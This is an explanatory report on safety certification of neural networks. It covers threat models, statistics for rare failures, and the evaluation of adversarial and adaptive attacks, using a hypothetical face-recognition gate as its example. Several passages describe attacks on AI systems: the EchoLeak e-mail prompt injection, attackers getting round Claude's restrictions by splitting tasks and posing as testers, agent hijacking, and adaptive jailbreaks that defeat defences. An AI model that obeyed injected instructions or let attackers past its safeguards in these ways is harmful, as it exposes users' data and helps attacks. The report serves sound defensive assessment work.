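Valentin (2022) argues in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that assessors can leave attacks out when nobody seems likely to attempt one. The work is an ETH Zurich master's thesis, posted online in March 2024, and its main example is a model that works out an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images.

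Valentin builds on the point that attackers break the assumption of independent samples that ordinary tests rely on. He argues that if real images satisfy this assumption, adversarial examples will not occur naturally, or only with minimal likelihood. He concludes that nobody needs to defend against them unless an adversary exists.

The argument for leaving adversarial attacks out of an assessment is strongest when no outsider can influence the system's inputs, as with a model that reads temperature sensors inside a sealed reactor. Defences can also do harm, because making a model robust to attacks may reduce its accuracy. If a defence made a runway-detection model slightly less accurate in fog, it could cause accidents on ordinary flights while guarding against an attack that nobody was planning. An assessor who required such defences in every system could therefore make some products less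 safe.

But "minimal likelihood" may not be low enough for a widely used product. If 500 people pass each gate every day, the 200 gates handle 36.5 million passages a year. An input that occurs by chance once in a million passages would turn up about 36 times a year. Real inputs also change over time, for example when shops start selling a shirt whose print happens to open the gate.

The assessor also can't easily establish that a product has no adversary. At best, the assessor can find that nobody has a known reason to attack it at the time of approval, but the gate may stay in use for 15 years. In that time, a plant might start storing a more dangerous chemical, or a dispute might leave a former employee wanting revenge. An attacker may even have poisoned the training data before the product goes on sale. The thesis's discussion of adversaries doesn't cover data poisoning, because it deals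 with attacks on inputs to a finished model.

Valentin accepts that where an adversary exists, attacks on safety-critical systems can be catastrophic. He recommends hiding the model's details, restricting access to its training data, and keeping attackers away from the sensor and computer. He would leave mathematical proofs of robustness and practical defences out of the certification requirements for now, because the proofs cover too little and nobody knows what level of practical defence to require.

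These measures would not protect the gate. Valentin's table of attacks includes no way to stop an attacker who can both try inputs on the model and alter objects in the world, although he rates this combination as feasible. Anyone who can stand in front of the gate in a printed shirt can do both. The assessor should therefore assume an adversary for a gate on a public road. Valentin's rule is a reasonable way to save effort on sealed systems, as long as the manufacturer has to show why outsiders can't influence the inputs and the assessor reopens the question when circumstances change.

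### What the record of real attacks shows

Even where attackers exist, they may not use the methods researchers study. Many laboratory attacks rely on gradients, which are calculated from inside the model and show which small changes to an input will increase the error most. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

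Apruzzese and colleagues also studied web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence, apparently the same detector that Vassilev and colleagues mention. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and a small group that the researchers examined more closely used tricks known for decades. From this and other cases, they conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority.

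*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites this finding to argue that gradient attacks are impractical against software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients and the systems are not designed to let them submit queries. The second reason does not apply to the gate, since anyone can walk up to it and get a response.

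Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. An assessor would therefore be wrong to exclude the printed pattern because criminals don't calculate gradients, since calculating gradients is only one way to design such a pattern.

Other collections also show that attackers prefer simple methods. MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes both real incidents and exercises by researchers, so the number of entries is not a count of crimes. In one real incident, two people in China fooled a tax system's face check by feeding it fake video through a hijacked phone camera, and collected about $77 million. A test that only presented objects to the camera would have missed this attack.

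Two cases from 2025 involve language models. In June, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single e-mail make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak company data. Microsoft fixed it and said it knew of no affected customers. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in attacks on about 30 organisations. The attackers got round the model's restrictions by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing defences.

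The evidence supports starting with well-known attacks that take few resources. It gives weaker support for leaving out attacks that take many, because much of it comes from spam and phishing, where criminals need methods that are profitable across thousands of targets. A saboteur may need to succeed against only one target and could be willing to spend months on it.

Under-reporting limits the evidence further. An attack enters a public database only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and publishes it. Suppose intruders fool the gates ten times, and the plants notice one intrusion in five and publish one in four of those. Each intrusion then has a 5% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of the ten will is about 60%.

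The phishing data could also miss some attacks. The researchers looked at samples about which the detector was uncertain, so an attack that made it confidently accept a fake page would not have been among them. The 80,000 attempts on ID.me are likewise only those the company found. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, answering their own question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

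Plant operators could estimate how many intrusions they miss by sending testers through the gates without warning the guards. If staff notice 4 of 20 staged intrusions, about five real intrusions probably occur for every one they notice. Real intruders may hide better than testers, so this estimate could still be too low.

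## What random testing proves and how rarer failures are estimated

The laboratory tested the gate 30,000 times with ordinary strangers and found no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation from this result gives the highest plausible rate.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the gate admits an ordinary stranger in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

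$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For the gate, the bound is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. A claim of one in a million needs about 3 million clean trials, which would take a laboratory more than eight years at 1,000 trials a day. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the laboratory would need about 47,000 trials to support the claim of one in 10,000.

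The 95% describes how often the method works, not how likely this gate is to be safe. A gate that admits one stranger in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. If 20 manufacturers each submitted such a gate, about one gate would show no failures.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the laboratory recruited 300 strangers and each of them tried 100 times. If the gate consistently mistakes certain people for employees, the number of different people matters more than the number of trials, and a test without a failure shows only that at most about 1% of strangers are mistaken this way. The test report should therefore give both the number of people and the number of trials.

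Random testing becomes impractical for very low failure rates. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* describes a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without an accident. The company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles, and even if it had no accidents, it would have only 63% confidence that the accident rate is low enough. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 300 million accident-free miles. For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the same confidence would require 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

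A clean record is also weak evidence about use that goes far beyond the length of the test. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *n* are clean too is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over one half. If ten strangers a day walk up to each of the 200 gates by mistake, another 30,000 strangers will have done so in 15 days. The assessor should then put the probability of at least one wrong admission in that time at almost 50%. Somebody with good reason, from outside the test, to expect a low failure rate could be more optimistic.

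### Why the bound does not apply to attackers

The rule of three limits the failure rate for inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of strangers in the test population who look like *x*, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the gate admits such a person. The laboratory's trials limit the average

$$p_D = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x).$$

Attackers have a different mix of appearances, *A*(*x*), and therefore a different average, *p_A*. If no appearance is more than *M* times as common among attackers as among the test population, *p_A* is at most *M* × *p_D*. If *p_D* is one in 10,000, this limit is useless once *M* reaches 10,000, because it is then at least 100%.

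Suppose one stranger in a billion wears the printed pattern by chance. An attacker who always wears it makes it a billion times as common, so *M* is a billion. Among ordinary strangers, the pattern adds only one wrong admission per five billion, so even three billion random trials would more likely than not include no admission caused by the pattern.

The same statistics apply to attacks if the laboratory carries them out. If a pattern fails in all 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1%. For the 20 successes in 100 attempts, the plausible range for the success rate is about 13% to 29%. Each figure applies only to the pattern tested, worn in the same way in front of similar cameras.

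### Repeated tries

If one try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At 20% a try, this gives the earlier figure of 89% for ten tries, and 14 tries take it past 95%. The same formula applies when a manufacturer repeats a test. A gate that admits one stranger in 10,000 has a 5% chance of admitting none in a test of 30,000 trials. If the manufacturer repeats the whole test 14 times, it has a better than even chance of getting at least one clean run to submit, so the assessor should ask for the results of every run.

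The formula can be badly wrong when tries are not independent. Suppose an attacker has ten patterns, of which two always open the gate and eight never do, so the average success rate is 20%. If the attacker picks one pattern at random and wears it ten times, the chance of getting in is still only 20%, because a pattern that fails once will keep failing. Trying each pattern once is certain to work. To find out whether success depends on the pattern or varies from try to try, the laboratory has to repeat the same pattern with the same wearer at the same gate, and report the results for each pattern separately. Tries also affect each other if attackers learn from a refusal, which raises their chances, or if a guard becomes suspicious, which lowers them.

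When each try has its own known probability *p_i*, and chance decides each one independently, the formula becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this version for language models, which usually generate text partly at random. The same question can therefore get a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once.

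In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. Phi-4 gave no harmful answer to the other 73% in 10,000 tries each, so the rule of three puts the probability for each of those questions below about 3 in 10,000. An average over all the questions would hide the difference between those questions and the 27% that did produce a harmful answer.

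A program judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, these mistakes alone would produce at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of the questions. It was probably more accurate than that, since it flagged an answer to only 18% of the questions for one model, Olmo-3-7B. Estimating very rare failures still requires a judge whose error rate is much lower than the failure rate.

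### Learning from weaker versions of the system

Testers can find rarer failures if they know which situations are likely to cause them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* uses two simulated systems, a car that should not hit a wall and a humanoid robot that should not fall over. In a typical case, the fully trained robot fell only once in about 110,000 runs, which gave testers too few falls to learn from. But versions from partway through training fell much more often.

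The researchers recorded the starting conditions and outcome of each training run. They trained a second network on these records to predict how likely the system was to fail under given starting conditions. When they tested the finished system, they drew starting conditions in the usual way but mostly ran those with a high predicted chance of failure.

A test that concentrates on risky cases finds too many failures, so the researchers corrected for this with importance sampling, which gives each result a weight. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a starting condition in ordinary use and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

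$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where *c_i* is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it does not.

In the gate example, suppose a predictor marks 1% of strangers as risky and the laboratory uses them in half of its 10,000 trials. Each failure among them then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a failure. If the gate wrongly admits ten of them and nobody else, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02/10,000, or one in 50,000.

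However, the 5,000 clean trials with other strangers are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 in 10,000 in that group, about 30 times the estimate of one in 50,000. The laboratory can therefore quote that estimate with confidence only if it has reason to believe that the predictor put nearly all the failures in the risky group.

In the simulations, the method needed far fewer runs than random testing to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. It took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the robot. The method also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the robot's control program. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36, while the predictor led to a version that was more than three times as reliable.

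The method depends on the finished system failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If later training removes the old weaknesses and creates new ones, testers who rely on the predictor will choose the wrong cases, and a small test will often underestimate the failure rate. An assessor can ask the gate's manufacturer to keep its earlier models and their test results, but should not accept a low estimate without some random trials as well.

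### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Importance sampling often works badly with images because small errors in the weights multiply across pixels. A 1% error per pixel over 1,000 pixels can distort a weight by a factor of about 21,000. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones.

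Suppose a tester wants to know what share of random printed patterns would open the gate. The gate's software gives each pattern a score for how closely it resembles an employee, and the gate opens above a certain score. Multilevel splitting would work like this:

1. Generate 10,000 random patterns and score them.
2. Keep the 1,000 with the highest scores. A random pattern has about a 10% chance of reaching this level.
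3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Change each copy slightly, many times over, and reject any change that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat the selection and the changes until the level reaches the score that opens the gate.
5. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

If six rounds each keep 10%, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In general,

$$p=P_1\times P_2\times\dots\times P_K,$$

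where *P_k* is the chance that an input which has reached one level also reaches the next.

Webb and colleagues tested the splitting method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They used 500 safety properties, and mathematical proofs had already shown that the network could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172 and no others. Random testing missed eight of the rarest, even with 10 billion samples. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, and a random test took about three minutes. Thirty repetitions of splitting gave almost identical estimates, which agreed with random testing where it could also measure the probability. The estimates became less accurate when each round kept up to half of the samples instead of 10%.

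The method would be much harder to use on a physical gate. With the settings in that test, each round required scoring 10 million changes (10,000 × 1,000), too many to test with people in printed shirts. The laboratory would have to use a software copy of the gate, then check whether real fabric, cameras and lighting give the same results.

Splitting also needs a score for how close each attempt came to causing a failure, because the early rounds contain only near misses. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* rejected splitting because its simulations showed only whether a system had failed. A laboratory can't use splitting either if the manufacturer lets it see only whether the gate opens.

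When no failure exists, the splitting could go on forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. An assessor should read that zero as "probably below the minimum", not as proof that the gate is safe. The software may also have missed a group of failures that its small changes could not reach.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

A developer may test a chatbot on a thousand questions before millions of people use it. Jones and colleagues forecast failures that such a test has not yet produced. For each test question, they estimate the probability of an unwanted answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones suggest how likely the worst question in a much larger sample would be to get an unwanted answer.

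The forecast uses only the ten questions with the highest probabilities. Each probability *p* becomes a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values. In a test of 1,000 questions, one question in 1,000 reaches the highest score, two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. The researchers fit a straight line through the ten points,

$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b,$$

where ψ_*n* is the score that one question in *n* reaches. They then extend the line to find the score that one question in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. It holds if the highest scores follow one particular pattern, known as a Gumbel tail.

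To test the forecasts on versions of Anthropic's Claude, the researchers generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

| | Extrapolation from the top ten | Simple curve through all results |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for the worst question | factor of about 50 | factor of about 250 |
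| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extrapolated forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, they collected complete answers and searched them for keywords that suggested useful instructions. The typical error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5.

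The gate's manufacturer could try the same approach with the similarity scores of its 30,000 strangers. The rule of three doesn't take into account how close a stranger came to getting in, whereas extrapolation does. But the line would be based on only ten points, so another group of strangers could give a noticeably different one. The line may also stop being straight beyond the range of the test. For instance, if no employee's identical twin took part, the ten highest scores don't show how the gate would treat one.

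Extrapolation is therefore useful as a warning but weak as the only support for approval. If a manufacturer forecasts a failure rate of one in a million and the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 50, the true rate could be one in 20,000. If the forecast rate is unacceptably high, the manufacturer has a reason to look for the problem before anyone encounters it in use.

### Rare outputs of language models

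Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a particular word, or part of a word, would be a language model's top prediction for what comes next. To check the estimates, they measured the true probabilities by running each of three small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. These probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

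Two of their methods searched for inputs that produce the rare word and corrected the result with importance sampling. Two others extrapolated from the numbers inside the model, without needing to find such an input. The search methods gave the best estimates. One of the extrapolation methods was also clearly better than random testing, and the other was barely better.

The internal methods are still interesting because a search can miss a failure even when its probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled code, as security software does with passwords. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, even though it is easy to work out how likely a random input is to produce it. A hidden trigger planted in a model could be similarly hard to find by searching.

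Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest words, because they had found no input that worked. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results using the known true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the numbers inside the model. Their method was usually the most accurate when they penalised high and low estimates about equally. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, the better of Wu and Hilton's internal methods scored best, because it tended to overestimate.

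In safety approval, underestimating the failure rate is usually worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate can let a dangerous product through, whereas an overestimate leads to more testing. But an assessor who always prefers the highest estimate may reject good products. It seems better to check how often each method has underestimated the rate on problems with known answers, and to add a margin to its estimate.

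Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, but estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed question. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly asking the original model, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. However, harmless rewording of a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is poor evidence about other wordings.

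These methods need access to the inside of the model, which an outside laboratory may not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a splitting method that needs only the model's answers. It uses a second language model to turn lists of random numbers into prompts, then moves step by step towards prompts that cause worse behaviour. The researchers looked for extremely long answers, and in most models also for endlessly repetitive ones, which waste computing time. They found severe cases in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with only 200 prompts.

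The estimated probabilities varied considerably when the researchers changed the second model, because that model determines which prompts are likely. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often users will see the behaviour. A manufacturer that quoted such a figure as its product's failure rate would be misusing it.

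### Which inputs each estimate assumes

| Method | Inputs that the estimate assumes | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Drawn as in the test, such as ordinary strangers | Many trials |
| Failure predictor, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* | Starting conditions as they normally occur in the simulation | Results from weaker versions |
| Splitting, Webb and colleagues | Random changes within set limits, all equally likely | A score for near misses |
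| Extrapolation, Jones and colleagues | Future questions of the same kind as the test questions | A probability for each question |
| Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu | Words chosen independently at random from fixed lists | The inside of the model |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | One fixed question, with random answers | A copy of the model to alter |
| RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues | Prompts made from random numbers | The model's answers |

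None of these assumptions describes an attacker who studies the system and changes tactics. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their questions to the model, and leave this for later research. Webb and colleagues say that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the number of failures. They add that the dangerous inputs may even have a probability of exactly zero, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a ratio of two whole numbers.

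The methods can still help against attackers because most also produce examples of failures. If splitting finds a pattern that opens the gate, the laboratory can print and test it regardless of its estimated probability, and the example is then better evidence than the estimate.

A laboratory could also sample attackers instead of inputs. Suppose it hires 50 independent designers, gives each a month and the same information about the gate, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, at most about 6% of such designers would succeed. This bound is meaningful evidence about attackers, but it is expensive to obtain, and 6% could still be too many if a determined saboteur can choose whom to hire.

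### The draft standard on statistical methods

The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), on statistical tests of neural networks, covers several of these methods. DIN lists it as a draft from February 2026 (*ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, 2026), so the text may still change. The draft requires an organisation to describe the conditions in which the system will operate, justify its choice of test data, and compare the results for each part of those conditions with a separate threshold. The separate thresholds make it harder to hide a weakness in an overall average.

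The draft's section on estimating how likely a system is to violate a requirement gives the splitting method of Webb and colleagues as an example. The organisation must choose a critical probability before the test, and the system counts as robust for that requirement if the probability of a violation is below this value. According to the draft, such methods can't provide the guarantees of a mathematical proof, but they can find examples of failures.

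The draft doesn't specify a sample size or a confidence level, so a gate could appear to pass after too few trials. Suppose the gate's manufacturer sets the critical probability at one in 1,000 and runs 100 trials without a failure. The estimated failure probability is zero, which is below the critical probability. But by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3%, or 30 times the critical probability. The assessor should therefore compare the critical probability with the upper bound, not the estimate. To pass on that basis, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

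The draft's very short section on adversarial robustness suggests measuring how often the system gives a wrong answer when an attack algorithm is allowed to change each input by up to a fixed amount. This measure may not cover attacks that use a bold printed pattern, as may the definition of an adversarial example in the EU's draft cybersecurity standard.

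## Searching for attacks and judging whether the search was good enough

To test whether an attacker could fool a system, testers usually run a program that searches for inputs the system gets wrong, within limits on what the attacker can change. If the program finds one, the system has a real weakness. If it finds none, the system may be strong, or the search may have been too weak to find its failures. Researchers have repeatedly judged systems to be strong when the search was inadequate.

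### How a search works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

As before, *x* is the original input, *y* its correct answer and *L* the loss. θ stands for the numbers inside the model and *S* for the set of changes the attacker can make. At the gate, the attacker needs a particular error, which is to be mistaken for an employee, so a tester would maximise how closely the altered picture resembles an employee's stored photograph.

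The standard search method is projected gradient descent. On an image, it works like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limits.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter or darker value would increase the error.
3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
4. If a pixel has moved further than the limit allows, put it back at the limit. This is the "projection".
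5. Repeat, often 100 times or more, then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

As a formula, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big),$$

where α is the step size, sgn keeps only the direction of the gradient, and Π is the projection. Take a pixel with a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If more brightness always increases the error, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays at 128.

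A gradient-based search for the largest error can get stuck on a minor peak and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended on many different peaks of about the same height. The researchers conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would find much worse errors, but accepted that a few isolated higher peaks might exist.

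Calculating a gradient requires access to the model's internals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers with full access, attackers who see the model's scores, and attackers who see only its final answer, such as whether a gate opens. The manufacturer can give testers full access, which lets them find attacks in days that an outsider might need months to find.

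The fairest approach is to test the gate with full access first, because a supplier may leak the model, or an attacker may buy a second-hand gate and take it apart. Since a manufacturer could object that full access is an unrealistic standard, a separate test can then measure how hard it is to find and use the same weaknesses from outside.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Bad settings for projected gradient descent can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that with a fixed step size, the search usually stalls after a few steps, so running it for longer hardly helps. A search reported as running for 1,000 steps may therefore have stopped making progress early on.

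AutoAttack is a fixed set of four searches with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve their step size when progress slows. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth uses no gradients and is limited to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four searches fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robustness than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

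Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, and run its tests independently of each model's developers. The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The table gives some RobustBench results as of April 2026.

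| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| ClusTR, a defence from 2020 | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Model trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked model, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The undefended model and the highest-ranked one differ in accuracy by about one percentage point on ordinary images and by almost 74 points under attack. Even the highest-ranked model misclassifies more than a quarter of images that an attacker has slightly altered. On RobustBench's ranking for a harder collection with 100 classes, the best known accuracy under attack is 42.66%.

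Some robustness claims have held up well. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate under attack, and years of stronger attacks have reduced the figure for their method by only about two percentage points.

Progress seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard date from 2024. It also found that robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models of identical design, depending on the ranking. A similar loss at the gate could mean refusing more employees, so the manufacturer should report accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack.

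All these robustness figures are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. The leaderboard also excludes models that behave randomly, have no usable gradients, or run their own search before answering, because the standard attacks can fail on such models even when the models are weak. For example, if the gate's software adds random noise to each picture, a good AutoAttack result is much less convincing.

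### When the search fails and the model is still weak

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked mainly by making the gradients useless for guiding a search for errors, but the errors remained. Searches designed to cope with this completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other.

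They also listed five signs that a search is failing:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| Attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them | More information should help the attacker |
| Unlimited changes don't always succeed | With no limit, any model can be fooled |
| Random changes find errors that the search missed | A directed search should do better than chance |
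| A larger limit doesn't increase success | More freedom should help the attacker |

In the unlimited test of the gate, the software may change every pixel by any amount, so it could turn the stranger's picture into an employee's photograph. If the search still fails, it is broken, and its results under stricter limits are worthless.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, although some researchers had begun to treat a clean result on all five checks as proof that a defence was sound. An assessor can reject a search that shows one of the signs, but needs other evidence to accept one that shows none.

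By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences also tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break the specific defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 of the recent defences they selected, almost all of which had already been tested this way. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones that had failed.

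Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Their conclusion conflicts somewhat with the aim of AutoAttack, and later results on RobustBench support it. MeanSparse is an add-on from 2024 that developers can apply to a finished model. The table shows how three models performed with and without it.

| Model | Without the add-on | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under an adaptive attack |
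|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Model for 100 classes | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the add-on seemed to improve all three models. The adaptive attack lowered each one's score below that of the same model without the add-on. The differences are small, but a manufacturer that relied on AutoAttack, the standard test, would have reported an improvement that probably wasn't real.

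Automatic tools are useful for finding bad searches early. *Auto-ART* (2026) first checks for signs of misleading gradients, then tests several kinds of limit on how an attacker can change the input. Testing more than one kind is sensible because a model trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may still be weak against large changes to a few.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

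Developers often test chatbot defences on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 such defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates of near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two prompt-injection defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

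Nasr and colleagues held a contest in which over 500 people tested two defences, producing 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. The testers succeeded in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks never succeeded. Programs are much better than people at attacking image models, but Nasr and colleagues find that skilled people still routinely outperform programs at attacking language models. An assessor should therefore not accept a chatbot on the evidence of automated tests alone.

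These results show that the defences can be beaten, but not how much effort it takes. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That standard is right when the attacker might be a saboteur at a chemical plant. A spammer who needs to make a profit on each message might give up well before the day was over, so the cost of the attack deserves more weight for less dangerous products.

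Government testers have found a similar gap with agents, which are language models that act for a user, for instance by reading and answering e-mails. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at an agent. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. After testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model, the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

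Repeating each attack several times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' summary of the results. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, two tries would have been enough to reach 82%. The attacks must therefore have failed repeatedly on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others, so the assessor should ask to see the results for each task.

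### What large competitions measure

Public competitions provide far more attempts than a laboratory could make. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on agents built on 22 language models. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3%.

That low rate understates the danger because it includes every participant's failed experiments, whereas a real attacker would use whatever had worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports a benchmark built from the contest's attacks, which succeeded almost 100% of the time across all the agents tested. This figure overstates what a beginner could do, because the researchers picked attacks that were known to work, but it is the more realistic of the two for someone who can copy a published attack.

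The rates are better for comparing models. In Gray Swan's table of the contest results, attacks succeeded in 6.49% of 76,228 conversations with Llama 3.3 70B, the most vulnerable model. Even these comparisons require care, because two other models joined late and faced fewer attempts, so participants had less time to learn their weaknesses.

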